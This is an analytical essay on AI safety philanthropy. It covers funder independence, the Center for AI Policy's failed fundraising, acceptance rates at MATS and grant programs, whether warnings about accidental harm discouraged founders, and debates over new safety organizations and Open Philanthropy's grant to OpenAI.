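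Another commenter answered that the curse is only one consideration, because central funding also leaves good projects without money, and it wasn't obvious whether that was a smaller mistake than funding harmful ones. Schubert agreed and said he had only wanted to mention something the post had left out. In the arithmetic above, the answer depends on how common harmful projects are and how much damage they do, and nobody in the discussion tried to estimate either.

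A third commenter defended having few grantmakers. Much of what grantmakers need to know about an applicant is private or hard to put into words, and three to five close colleagues can share it more easily than a hundred strangers. A specialty may also have only about 50 real experts, so more grantmakers would just consult the same people. The donors had also given their money because they trusted the small teams that would spend it. The point about experts most weakens the case for more funders, because new funders who rely on the same experts might not be independent of the old ones.

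One suggestion in the thread avoids much of the disagreement. Funders could keep the same number of grantmakers but recruit them from different countries and academic backgrounds. They could then add grantmakers in areas such as global health, where a bad project does less damage.

### Whether refusals spread

Funders consult one another. Vollmer explained that when EA Funds thought a project was worth funding but might do harm, it leaned toward refusing, to avoid acting alone. If other grantmakers looked carefully at the risk and agreed that the project was worth funding, EA Funds could go ahead. It also sometimes learned of new problems from these conversations. Consultation can therefore save a project or stop one, but because EA Funds leaned toward refusing risky projects, other funders' doubts carried a lot of weight.

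Vollmer also mentioned that in the last quarter of 2020, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had approved three of the same grants without realizing it, so they evidently weren't discussing every applicant then.

An exchange in May 2026 suggests that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, and SFF still judge grants separately. It took place in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving recruiting post. A commenter who had sometimes chosen grants for SFF named five organizations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't find such groups if SFF's temporary grantmakers could do so in a month or two. The post's author replied that a good organization might lack money because it wanted a wider range of donors, it fell below Coefficient Giving's standard for new spending, or nobody had found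 time to look at its latest plans. The author also knew things that counted against some of SFF's grantees, and wondered whether SFF would have funded them with more time and context. Another reader suggested telling SFF which explanation applied to which group.

SFF made those grants despite Coefficient Giving's doubts, so one funder's doubts do not automatically spread to every other funder. But SFF's independence came partly from not having the private information. If that information was important, SFF may have funded some groups by mistake, and sharing it would improve SFF's decisions while making the two funders more alike.

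Lightcone, which Habryka runs, is another counterexample. For a time it could not get money from Open Philanthropy, although Eli Rose, who worked at Open Philanthropy, publicly vouched for its work. It found other donors, and in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was among the first to contribute to Lightcone Commons. But Lightcone was already well known and had rich supporters, so its survival doesn't show what would happen to the engineer.

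### The Center for AI Policy

The critics' best-documented case is the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress to require safety audits of the most advanced AI systems. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported in May 2025 that it had held 406 meetings with congressional staff in under two years. Three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. CAIP had ten staff, needed at least $1.6 million a year, and had about $150,000 left, enough to last to the end of that month.

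A year earlier, money had been easy to find. Several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting a new employee took him about 80 hours, while raising the money for a year of that person's salary took one. Then eight funders turned CAIP down: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the blogger Scott Alexander, and JueYan Zhang, who founded AISTOF. Green-Lowe said that none shared a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding. CAIP closed soon afterward.

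How much an outsider should learn from eight refusals depends on whether the funders judged independently. Under the earlier probabilities, with 5% taken as the chance that a funder backs a project that isn't worth the money, eight independent funders would all refuse a worthwhile project 6% of the time and a poor one 66% of the time. Someone who initially thought CAIP equally likely to be worthwhile or poor should then put the chance that it was worthwhile at 8%. If all eight took their opinion from the same person, the refusals count as only one, and the chance is 42%. The remark about third parties suggests that the funders' judgments were partly independent. The earlier enthusiasm suggests the same, since half an hour is long enough to meet someone but not to check an organization's work, and those donors had probably relied on CAIP's reputation too.

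Open Philanthropy gave Green-Lowe some reasons by email. It thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes". It also considered CAIP's lobbying record too weak to meet the especially high standard it applied to lobbying groups. These groups have fewer possible donors because gifts to them aren't tax-deductible. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work, but that other policy groups were more promising and Longview's donors couldn't fund them all. Neither funder said that CAIP was harmful.

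CAIP had also hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members early on. People familiar with the funding told a former employee that these problems mattered more than any general reluctance to pay for advocacy. SFF had supported CAIP more than once, which is hard to reconcile with a veto by Open Philanthropy.

Green-Lowe blamed the funders' backgrounds more than any agreement among them. In his series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that advocates should outnumber researchers. He thought funders preferred research because most of their staff had been researchers and they judged applications too informally. By his count, the five main institutional funders had the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and 5 with experience of political advocacy.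 He wanted them to hire political professionals and score applications against published criteria.

If Green-Lowe is right, eight funders could reach the same verdict without discussing CAIP, because the same kind of person read the application at each one. This is the shared blind spot the 2022 post warned about, and it would remain even if funders stopped talking to one another. But funders can also agree because they have noticed the same real problem. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives a reason other than taste for favoring research, namely that it was hard to tell which policy goals would help and which would do harm. Several careful funders might have worried about that independently.

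A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suspected a different shared bias. Many large funders invest in AI companies or are close to people who do, so they might avoid groups that could slow the industry. The reader was not confident that this explained CAIP's trouble, and pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP and other groups that want to slow AI development.

Green-Lowe later said he would probably have accepted the judgment if a funder had told him whom CAIP had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic. The engineer is in a similar position, except that she has had one refusal rather than eight.

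### Whether the money goes to people funders already know

Much of the money goes to existing grantees, partly by design. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published by Coefficient Giving in September 2026, says that the funder encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Epoch's new grant is more than double what it received in the previous four years.

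Founders can also get large grants without an existing organization. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research group led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking to its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. But Irving was already a prominent AI safety researcher, and Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, so these grants don't show that a founder without a reputation could get funded.

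A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This leaves fewer colleagues who can block an unusual project or catch a harmful one. A founder still has to interest the first grantmaker, and most grants begin with Coefficient Giving's own search rather than an application.

### Other ways to divide the decision

*Issues with centralised grantmaking* preferred regranting to the other alternatives. The post praised the FTX Future Fund's regranting program, but raised the concern that the fund would pick regrantors who shared its biases. The program let many people choose grants, but all the money came from FTX, so every regrantor lost their budget when the company collapsed.

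Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, raises money from several donors and publishes its grants. Its regrantors decide independently and can pay within days. It made 234 grants in 2025, so regranting reaches many small projects, but nobody appears to have compared these projects' results with those of a central fund. SFF, which has several evaluators, has funded groups that larger funders passed over, including CAIP. But CAIP's closure shows that one dissenting funder can do little for an organization that needs $1.6 million a year.

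The first EA Angel Group, a network of donors, planned a compromise in which members would agree not to fund anything they broadly considered harmful, but any member could fund a project that the others merely found uninteresting. A participant in the 2022 discussion described this plan but did not say how it had worked in practice.

The earlier model can show what such a rule might achieve. Suppose each of five independent funders recognizes a harmful project as harmful 60% of the time and mistakes a good project for a harmful one 5% of the time. As before, each wants to back 30% of good projects and 5% of harmful ones. Each is indifferent to any project it neither wants to back nor considers harmful.

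| Rule | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| Any funder can pay | 83% | 23% |
| Any funder can pay unless three object | 83% | 11% |
| Any funder can pay unless someone objects | 66% | 0.5% |
| Two funders must share the cost | 47% | 2% |

The Angel Group's rule, here requiring three objections to block a project, halves the number of harmful projects while still funding almost as many good ones. Letting any one funder block a project stops nearly all harmful projects, but it works well only if funders seldom see harm where there is none. If they wrongly object to 20% of good projects, a good project's chance of being funded falls to 30%, no better than with one funder, compared with 80% under the three-objection rule.

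Requiring two funders is better than having only one on both counts, and parts of the field already work this way. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can lead Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. This keeps a policy group from looking like one billionaire's project, but it also means a new group may get nothing from a willing funder until it finds another.

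### New funders in 2025 and 2026

Three of the nine funders in the table gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but expect to give in 2026. BlueDot Impact makes quick grants to new people and projects, and Lightcone Commons plans four rounds a year, so both are open to someone like the engineer. The *AI safety funder bulletin* said the LTFF, where she might once have applied first, was in a transitional period in mid-2026. EA Funds has replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund.

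Some funders have already made up for others' mistakes. Coefficient Giving admitted in 2025 that it had been slow to recognize that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that AISTOF had been making its own grants in that area. It also said that it and Good Ventures supplied a "concentrated share" of the field's money, and that other funders could correct its blind spots.

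More donors are entering the field, but many may rely on the same advice. Coefficient Giving was advising over 20 individual donors on AI safety in 2025, and dozens by May 2026. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported that people expect Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. Coefficient Giving has also set up pooled funds, which Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* called a tempting choice for a newly rich effective altruist with little free time.

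Donors to policy work may also find few groups to choose from. In *The Flood*, Leicht complained that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organizations, most of which think alike and have good reason to protect their position. New donors would then have to wait or give those groups more than they can use well. If Leicht is right, the engineer's group might be what these donors need, but they would naturally ask the established groups about her.

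Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to the Associated Press, so it is too early to know how they will choose. Supposing the engineer's project is good, her chance of finding a backer would rise from 30% to 83% if five of these employees judged her application independently, but would stay at 30% if all five asked the same adviser.

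## Evidence that people were put off

If the engineer gives up after her rejection, a critic of the warnings might blame the adviser who told her how easily AI policy work goes wrong. A grantmaker might say that she lost an ordinary competition for money. The complaint that effective altruism discourages useful people covers both explanations, and it runs together four groups:

- applicants who were good enough, but for whom there was no place or no money
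- applicants whom evaluators thought not good enough
- applicants whose projects evaluators thought harmful
- people who never applied because someone had warned them that they might do damage.

Only the last two groups relate to downside risk, and there is much less evidence about them than about the first two.

### Job applicants in 2018 and 2019

The best-known account of discouragement is a pseudonymous post from 2019, *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. Its author had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. In twelve months the author applied for 20 positions in long-term work, movement building and grantmaking, and got no offers. The hours listed in the post add up to about 300, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, including 50 hours spent applying to one research program at Oxford. The author was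 paid for any of this time in only four of the 20 application processes.

Of the 20 applications, the author abandoned three, one employer never replied, and another hired nobody, which leaves 15 ordinary rejections. The author still found these hard to take, and came to feel that the movement had asked for people and then said it meant only capable ones, but admits that nobody said this. The author would have looked for other careers sooner with a better idea of the competition. None of the 20 entries mentions a worry about harm.

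Other applicants replied with their own figures. One had spent at least 101 hours on applications in 2018 before accepting a research post, which was possible because they had savings and could move back in with their parents. This commenter thought the movement was losing people in less comfortable positions. Another spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests, earned $1,530 for them, and got a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. A third pointed out that scientists with doctorates often search just as long for work in industry or at universities, so the hours alone don't show that effective altruist employers were unusually hard on applicants.

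Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes the same job market from the employer's side. More than a hundred people with very strong résumés applied to Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round. After three remote work tests and an interview, it invited 17 applicants to a three-month trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus one person who had done so well on the tests that they didn't need a trial.

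Muehlhauser concluded that the available talent was strong but that Open Philanthropy was bad at assessing it and putting it to work. Much of the job was new, so the team had no finished examples to show people. It usually couldn't tell whether someone suited the role until about two months into the trial. He suspected that several of the people Open Philanthropy turned away could excel there later. Many of the roughly 95 others with strong résumés therefore probably belong in the first group, but Open Philanthropy couldn't tell which ones.

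Other employers' experience more clearly separates strong applicants rejected for lack of places from applicants rejected on quality. According to *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, the research organization Rethink Priorities turned down people it would have loved to hire because it lacked money and managers. Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator, had about 20 places in 2019 and filled only 17 because nobody else met its standard. A year later the incubator had more than ten times as many applications for the same number of places, and its acceptance rate fell from 11.7% to under 1%.

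### Acceptance rates since then

Recent counts for AI safety jobs are scarce, but good ones exist for the training and grants that lead to such jobs. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a rate of 5.7%, even though MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes that program as its largest yet.

Three sets of grant figures give a comparison. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications in the first round of its alignment research fund. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) covers a program that funds many causes besides AI. The Long-Term Future Fund's figures are a manager's rough count from its database.

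| Program | Applications | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| Astral Codex Ten grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |
| UK AISI alignment fund, first round | over 800 | 60 | about 7% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2023 | 911 | 196 | 22% |

The LTFF's acceptance rate understates a serious applicant's chances. If the fund rejected its usual 40% or so of applications at a first reading, it funded roughly 36% of the rest. Acceptance rates are also a poor measure of how strict a funder is. The FTX Future Fund accepted only about 4% of applications in 2022, but an LTFF manager thought the Future Fund's standard was, if anything, well below the LTFF's in 2023.

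The MATS figures partly distinguish a lack of places from a lack of quality. In summer 2026, 804 applicants reached the stage of applying to particular mentors. The mentors gave 519 of them a work test or an interview and ranked 189 as people they would take. MATS offered places to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waiting list. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted.

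The 63 people on the waiting list are the clearest cases of applicants who missed out for lack of places. They are only 3% of the 2,077 applicants without an offer, but the true share who missed out for this reason must be higher, because mentors with more places would have ranked more people. When MATS still accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd, one of its directors, wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers with no better option. Marius Hobbhahn later tried to estimate how much such talent was going unused.

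Judgments of quality are also unreliable. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted admission fairly well but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, although part of any real relationship is hidden because mentors rated only people who had been good enough to get in. Rejection is therefore weak evidence about an applicant's ability. Repeat applicants to MATS did better than first-time applicants, though perhaps because only the more determined ones reapplied.

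Fear of harm can explain very little of this. On its largest track, MATS scored applicants on research skills (50%), technical skills (35%) and soft skills (15%), and did not score whether a person's project might do damage. The Astral Codex Ten program is less clear-cut. It turned down some good ideas for lack of money or because of conflicts of interest. It turned down others because it couldn't study them closely enough to feel comfortable supporting them, and some of that discomfort may have been about harm.

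### Applicants whose projects looked harmful

Nobody has published how many applicants funders refused because of possible harm, or how many of those applicants gave up. At the LTFF, the main reason for refusals was poor value.

Asking applicants wouldn't produce a reliable count either, because funders seldom told them why they were rejected. Some may have given up because a funder feared their project would do harm, without knowing that was the reason.

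Rumors can also exaggerate a funder's concern about harm. One LTFF grantmaker doubted that anything people do for the long-term future has much more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing more good than harm. By that standard, a careful reader could think that almost any project "might do harm", including ones the fund was glad to support. The remark that reached the engineer may have been only a routine caveat about a plan that was rejected because of its cost.

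### People who never applied

The most direct testimony that the warnings had bad effects comes from Jan Kulveit, who gave such warnings himself. In the 2019 discussion of anti-unicorns, the commenter Halffull suggested that people gave too much weight to this kind of harm. Kulveit didn't think they still did, but he said that people had at some point reduced the argument to something like "do not start projects, they fail and it is dangerous". He called this wrong and said that it had lost the movement some value.

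Kulveit thought the oversimplified message was a reaction to an earlier enthusiasm for recruiting people, founding groups and growing everything, and he considered that enthusiasm a problem too. Few projects had started recently, but he thought the mood was already shifting back and expected many new ones. According to another comment in the discussion, many people had begun to give the risk too little weight.

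Kulveit had no motive to exaggerate the harm done by a warning he believed in, so his admission is some evidence that people were put off. However, he named no one who had held back and no project that the movement had lost. The timing also makes it hard to blame the 80,000 Hours article for the message. Kulveit described a change of direction only six months after the article appeared, and Dalton and Vollmer were already correcting the same simplification in the month it came out. The crude version was probably spreading by word of mouth before most people had read the careful one.

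In a comment on *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, Peter Hurford, who was hiring for Rethink Priorities, invented a dialogue in which a man offers to donate $10,000 a year and is told to do direct work instead. When the man suggests researching biosecurity, he is told that he would probably mess it up, that he should leave it to an established Oxford institute, and that nobody can discuss it further because of information hazards. Hurford said he had dramatized the exchange for effect, and his main complaint was that the movement no longer valued donors. Still, the dialogue contains the pattern that critics object to: a warning about harm, deference to an established group, and a reason not to explain.

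There is better evidence that good people fail to apply for other reasons. Muehlhauser thought that 7 of the 17 people Open Philanthropy invited to its trial might plausibly not have applied without personal encouragement, and he thought the same of 3 of the 5 people it hired. By "plausibly" he meant a chance of at least 25%, so even at the minimum, about two of the 17 would be expected not to apply. He also reported that some people hesitated to apply because they didn't want to waste an organization's time, and he assured them that they wouldn't. Those people doubted their chances rather than fearing that they would do harm.

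Some people also misjudge the odds. One person who was thinking of applying to the LTFF guessed that its success rate was a tenth of the real figure. People who know the odds can still be put off, because applying is unpleasant. In the discussion of *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, one commenter suggested that an unemployed person who hates applying might value the time at £200 an hour, while someone with a job who enjoys it might put it at £5. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* urges people who feel unqualified to apply anyway, but this advice comes from one of the few applicants who succeeded. They got into the autumn 2026 program with no machine learning experience on their résumé.

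Founders have other reasons to hold back. EA Funds argues that the number of people who try to start something depends partly on how hard it is to try, and that most face months of uncertain fundraising when they could have a safe job. Some also lack contacts. The departing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund hoped that its successor would remain a place where people could apply at any time without an introduction. Any of these obstacles could explain the EA Meta Fund's shortage of applications just as well as the warnings could.

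Nobody appears to have published a first-person account of dropping an AI safety project because an adviser said it might do harm, and no survey of effective altruists or AI safety researchers appears to have included a question about it. The lack of accounts is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because a person who quietly drops a plan has little to write about, may agree with the advice, and could look careless to future employers by publishing the story. The 2019 job applicant used a pseudonym for fear of what employers outside the movement would find. But that applicant's post drew many detailed replies from discouraged people, and apart from Hurford's dialogue, the complaints were mostly about competition, time and money.

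### What one narrow rejection did to young scientists

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) measured how rejection affects people who almost succeed. It compared scientists who scored just above the funding threshold for the NIH's main health research grant with those who scored just below it. All had applied between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first application to the agency. The two groups were alike in every respect the study measured, except that the first group received grants averaging $1.3 million over five years.

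A narrow rejection raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. These scientists had years of training and a record of research, and roughly one in eight left because of a small difference in score. Some of those who left may have continued doing science with other funding.

The rejected scientists who stayed published about as many papers as those who had narrowly won, but in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners. One explanation is that rejection drove out the weaker scientists. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same share of people from the winning group, choosing those with many papers but few highly cited ones to improve the remaining winners' results. The rejected scientists still did better. Wang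 and colleagues concluded that failure itself had probably taught the rejected scientists something or made them try harder, though none of the mechanisms they could test explained the gap.

The two effects roughly cancel out. If 80 of 100 narrow winners and 67 of 100 narrow losers stay active, and each person who stays publishes ten papers in five years, the winners produce about 106 hits and the losers about 108. So counting the people who leave overstates what a field loses, at least in established science, where those who stay can apply again and continue much the same work.

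The finding that one refusal can end some people's efforts probably applies to AI safety too. The finding that those who stay improve is less certain to apply, because a policy group that never starts can't improve. The engineer also has no laboratory or university to keep her in the field while she tries again, but she can return to well-paid work, which makes quitting easier and less damaging for her. Wang and colleagues couldn't say whether their results hold for people who miss by a wide margin, and none of the scientists were told that their work might make the world worse. That message might discourage people more than a low score does, since trying harder doesn't obviously help.

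### How much the warnings explain

Downside-risk warnings account for a small part of the documented discouragement. Most of it comes from competition for jobs, fellowships and grants, and would have happened without the warnings.

The NIH result allows a rough estimate of how many people gave up after being refused over concerns about harm. In 2023 the LTFF seriously considered but did not fund about 350 applications. If refusal drove people away at the same rate as in the NIH study, about 44 applicants would have given up. If a fifth of the refusals were about harm, about 9 of those 44 would have been refused for that reason. The real rate could be quite different, since most of the applicants weren't near the threshold and some found money elsewhere.

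No such estimate is possible for people who never applied. Judging by Kulveit's comment, there were probably some, particularly around 2018. Even a small number could matter, because some founders contribute more than others. A warning that stopped the students who started MATS would have harmed the field more than losing many ordinary applicants, though the same warning might also have stopped someone else from doing serious damage.

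### A study that could settle it

An experiment could measure how warnings affect people now. An advising service or training program would ask people considering an AI safety project to write a one-page plan. It would then randomly assign a third of them to receive the standard advice about accidental harm, a third to receive the same advice with specific ways to make a project safer and an offer of a call, and a third to receive neutral advice about fundraising. Experts who didn't know which advice each person had received would rate the plans for promise and possible harm. After two years, the researchers would check who had applied for money, who had started, and who had gone ahead without consulting anyone.

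The ratings of the plans matter as much as the number of people who dropped out. The critics would be right if the people who dropped out after the standard advice mostly had promising, safe plans, but the advice would be working as intended if most of those plans were dangerous. If the second group dropped fewer good plans than the first but just as many bad ones, advisers would know how to rewrite the warning.

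If 20% of people given neutral advice go on to apply for funding, detecting a fall to 10% would take about 200 people in each group, and detecting a fall to 15% would take about 900. Three groups of 900 would be somewhat more people than applied to MATS for summer 2026, so only a large program or several working together could detect the smaller effect. Many participants will also have heard the warnings already, and for them the experiment would measure only the effect of hearing the warnings again.

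To find out what happened around 2018, researchers would need to survey people who considered a project then, including those who have since left the movement. The survey should ask why they stopped before it mentions warnings, because people tend to accept an explanation they are offered. Researchers should also compare rejected applicants' answers with the reasons in the funders' files. Lightcone Commons, which took over most of the LTFF's applications, would be a good place to start, if the applicants agreed.

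## Arguments over founding new AI safety organizations

In September 2023, five years after the 80,000 Hours article on accidental harm, Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that AI safety needed many more founders. He had just started Apollo Research and called the piece "certainly biased". He agreed that most people should normally join an existing organization, learn from its staff and help it grow, but he thought the circumstances were far from normal because the field was turning away so many capable people.

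### More people than places

Hobbhahn guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many able people as places for them. The low figure includes only people who could do useful work within a month of starting, while the high one includes people who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He admitted that he had no solid method and was relying on Apollo's first hiring round, the good people he had seen training programs and AI companies reject, and conversations with others who were hiring. He kept the underlying numbers private. The estimate is therefore one employer's impression, and it could easily be too high, since a researcher rejected by Apollo, Redwood and MATS may be counted three times.

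One commenter who fitted his description well had led a machine learning team, worked alone on AI safety for a year and a half, and applied to many safety groups without success. He later added that the discussion had led him to a good job, which suggests that some of the unused talent needed introductions more than new organizations.

Hobbhahn also claimed that the field would lose very little even if more than half of the new organizations failed. He argued that most of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work or would have joined teams that make AI more powerful, and that they could take their new skills elsewhere when a group closed. He suggested that funders offer up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year, so a failure would cost at most $1.5 million.

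This argument is convincing about the time of people whom nobody else would hire. But a new organization also uses money, advice from senior researchers and the attention of grantmakers, all of which were scarce in 2023.

Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, commented on the post that AI safety was a top priority there and that she would be excited to fund some new organizations. But she said a reader who started one would not necessarily find it easy to get money. She was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research. She had spent her first months on applicants who had lost funding when FTX collapsed, and was delaying an open call because she couldn't have kept up with the applications.

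Her other reason, which more staff would not have removed, was that in Open Philanthropy's experience, seed money for new organizations, particularly those with young founders, often led to complications that grants for study or academic research did not. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher standard for paying someone to found an organization than for paying the same person to do a doctorate. It had not had time to develop a general policy on new groups, so each one took longer to consider. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) added that even if the fund's income doubled, it would probably support more independent researchers and existing grantees before most new organizations.

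### Safety groups that speed up AI

A safety group may speed up the development of more powerful AI if AI companies use its discoveries or hire its staff, or if it becomes an AI company itself. When Ryan Kidd of MATS published *AI safety undervalues founders* in 2025, Oliver Habryka replied that the central examples of founders in AI safety were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd said he had in mind groups like Redwood and Apollo.

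Hobbhahn accepted that this risk called for caution. He suggested that groups ask trusted outsiders whether their work helps safety more than it helps AI development, and withhold results that don't. Funders could favor leaders with a record of caring about safety. He also thought many organizations could do little harm of this kind, because in 2023 any group with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train a model close to the frontier.

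Hobbhahn gave no source for the $50 million figure, and it is now too out of date to be much use to funders. According to *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, five technology companies now spend more on capital investment than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas. Someone with $50 million is therefore much further from the frontier than in 2023. But safety groups have more money too, and Coefficient Giving's recent grants to Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Resolution were each larger than $50 million. Hobbhahn's general point that most safety groups can't afford to compete with the leading companies still holds.

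A group can also speed up AI without training a frontier model. The essay traces ChatGPT back to projects that safety-minded researchers at OpenAI had worked on. In one, researchers trained a model to give the kinds of answers people had preferred when comparing its outputs. Another, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet, and the project's leader argued that models would be more honest if they could look things up. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code, and ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

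Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human preferences, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without it. The essay disputes this, citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Its author is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but complains that people who meant to make AI safer kept finding reasons to do what an ambitious AI company would have done anyway.

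These researchers worked inside a company that had the money to turn their ideas into a product, so the history partly supports Hobbhahn. If independent groups had offered more jobs, some of the researchers might have worked there instead. But independent groups can sell to the same companies. Habryka expected that encouraging young people to found something in "AI safety" would mostly produce startups selling practice environments for training AI, with only a vague connection to safety. Another commenter thought such products did some good, because deliberate deception would be easier to notice if AI systems lied and blundered less in ordinary use. Kidd knew of only two such startups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such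 startups would appear within a year or two.

Kidd estimated that about 80% of MATS alumni worked on AI safety and about 2% worked on AI capabilities at the leading companies, a ratio of 40 to 1. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, published in May 2023, MATS judged that one of its typical safety researchers was worth 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers. On those figures, each alumnus working on capabilities would have to do the work of 200 to 400 typical capabilities researchers to cancel out the 40 alumni working on safety.

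That sounds impossible for a typical person, but a few people at OpenAI may have had an effect of that size. The estimate also counts all safety work at AI companies as good, which Habryka would not. People can also react to persuasion in unexpected ways. A commenter who had helped run recruiting workshops for a safety institute from 2018 to 2020 said the workshops' most obvious effect was on a participant who decided to work on AI safety, quit an unrelated job a few months later, and joined OpenAI to work on capabilities. The commenter still guessed the workshops had done more good than harm.

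### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The funding decision that critics cite most often as harmful is Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million in general support over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

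Open Philanthropy thought the money alone would probably do good, but its case for the grant depended on the partnership with OpenAI. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for safety research and serious analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped to make safety research more respectable and to get to know leading AI researchers. Using the same reasoning as hits-based giving, it argued that OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, so even a small chance of influencing it justified a grant of that size.

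Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. More of the usual vetting might not have changed its decision to fund OpenAI, because some of the experts a careful funder would have consulted already worked there.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI drew criticism almost at once. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It argued that because OpenAI did not need the money much, it mainly gained an endorsement as a safety project.

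OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic. In November 2023, Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, and other directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. Two months before the vote, Hobbhahn had listed the grant among the bets that hadn't turned out as hoped and that might have made funders too conservative.

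The main defense of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is that OpenAI would have grown anyway. In *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, a commenter who had discussed the decision with Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI needed the grant to start at effectively zero. The commenter thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money sooner.

A critic replied that research depends partly on luck, and compared it to paying $1 million for each draw from an urn in which 1% of the balls win. If the $30 million had been OpenAI's only money, it would have had a 26% chance of drawing at least one winning ball. If it already had $100 million, another $30 million would have raised its chance from 63% to 73%. If it already had $300 million, the gain would have been about one percentage point. OpenAI's founding donors had talked about giving as much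 as $1 billion, but had given far less. The defender thought the urn was a bad comparison because investors will often pay for modest progress and a good story.

If Open Philanthropy's money made little difference, the board seat and the endorsement matter more. The defender said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admitted that a director's influence is hard to establish. Critics say that Open Philanthropy's support encouraged people to take jobs at OpenAI, and many of them worked on capabilities for years. But if Altman's removal had lasted, many of those critics might now think the seat was well worth the money.

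The OpenAI case is a serious warning to funders about paying for influence over an AI developer. It is weaker evidence about new safety groups in general, because OpenAI was never mainly a safety group. In its own announcement, Open Philanthropy described most of OpenAI's work as advancing the state of the art in AI.

### Dilution and the 2022 memo

Kidd blamed some of the shortage of founders on an influential memo from 2022, which argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because fast growth would dilute the quality of the field. The memo does not appear to be public, and Kidd summarized it in one sentence without naming its author. The nearest published version of the case is in MATS's May 2023 post, which listed three criticisms of programs like its own:

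- They train more researchers than there are jobs.
- Some of the people they train end up making AI more powerful.
- They bring in too many people who are naive or who defer too much, which makes the whole field reason worse.

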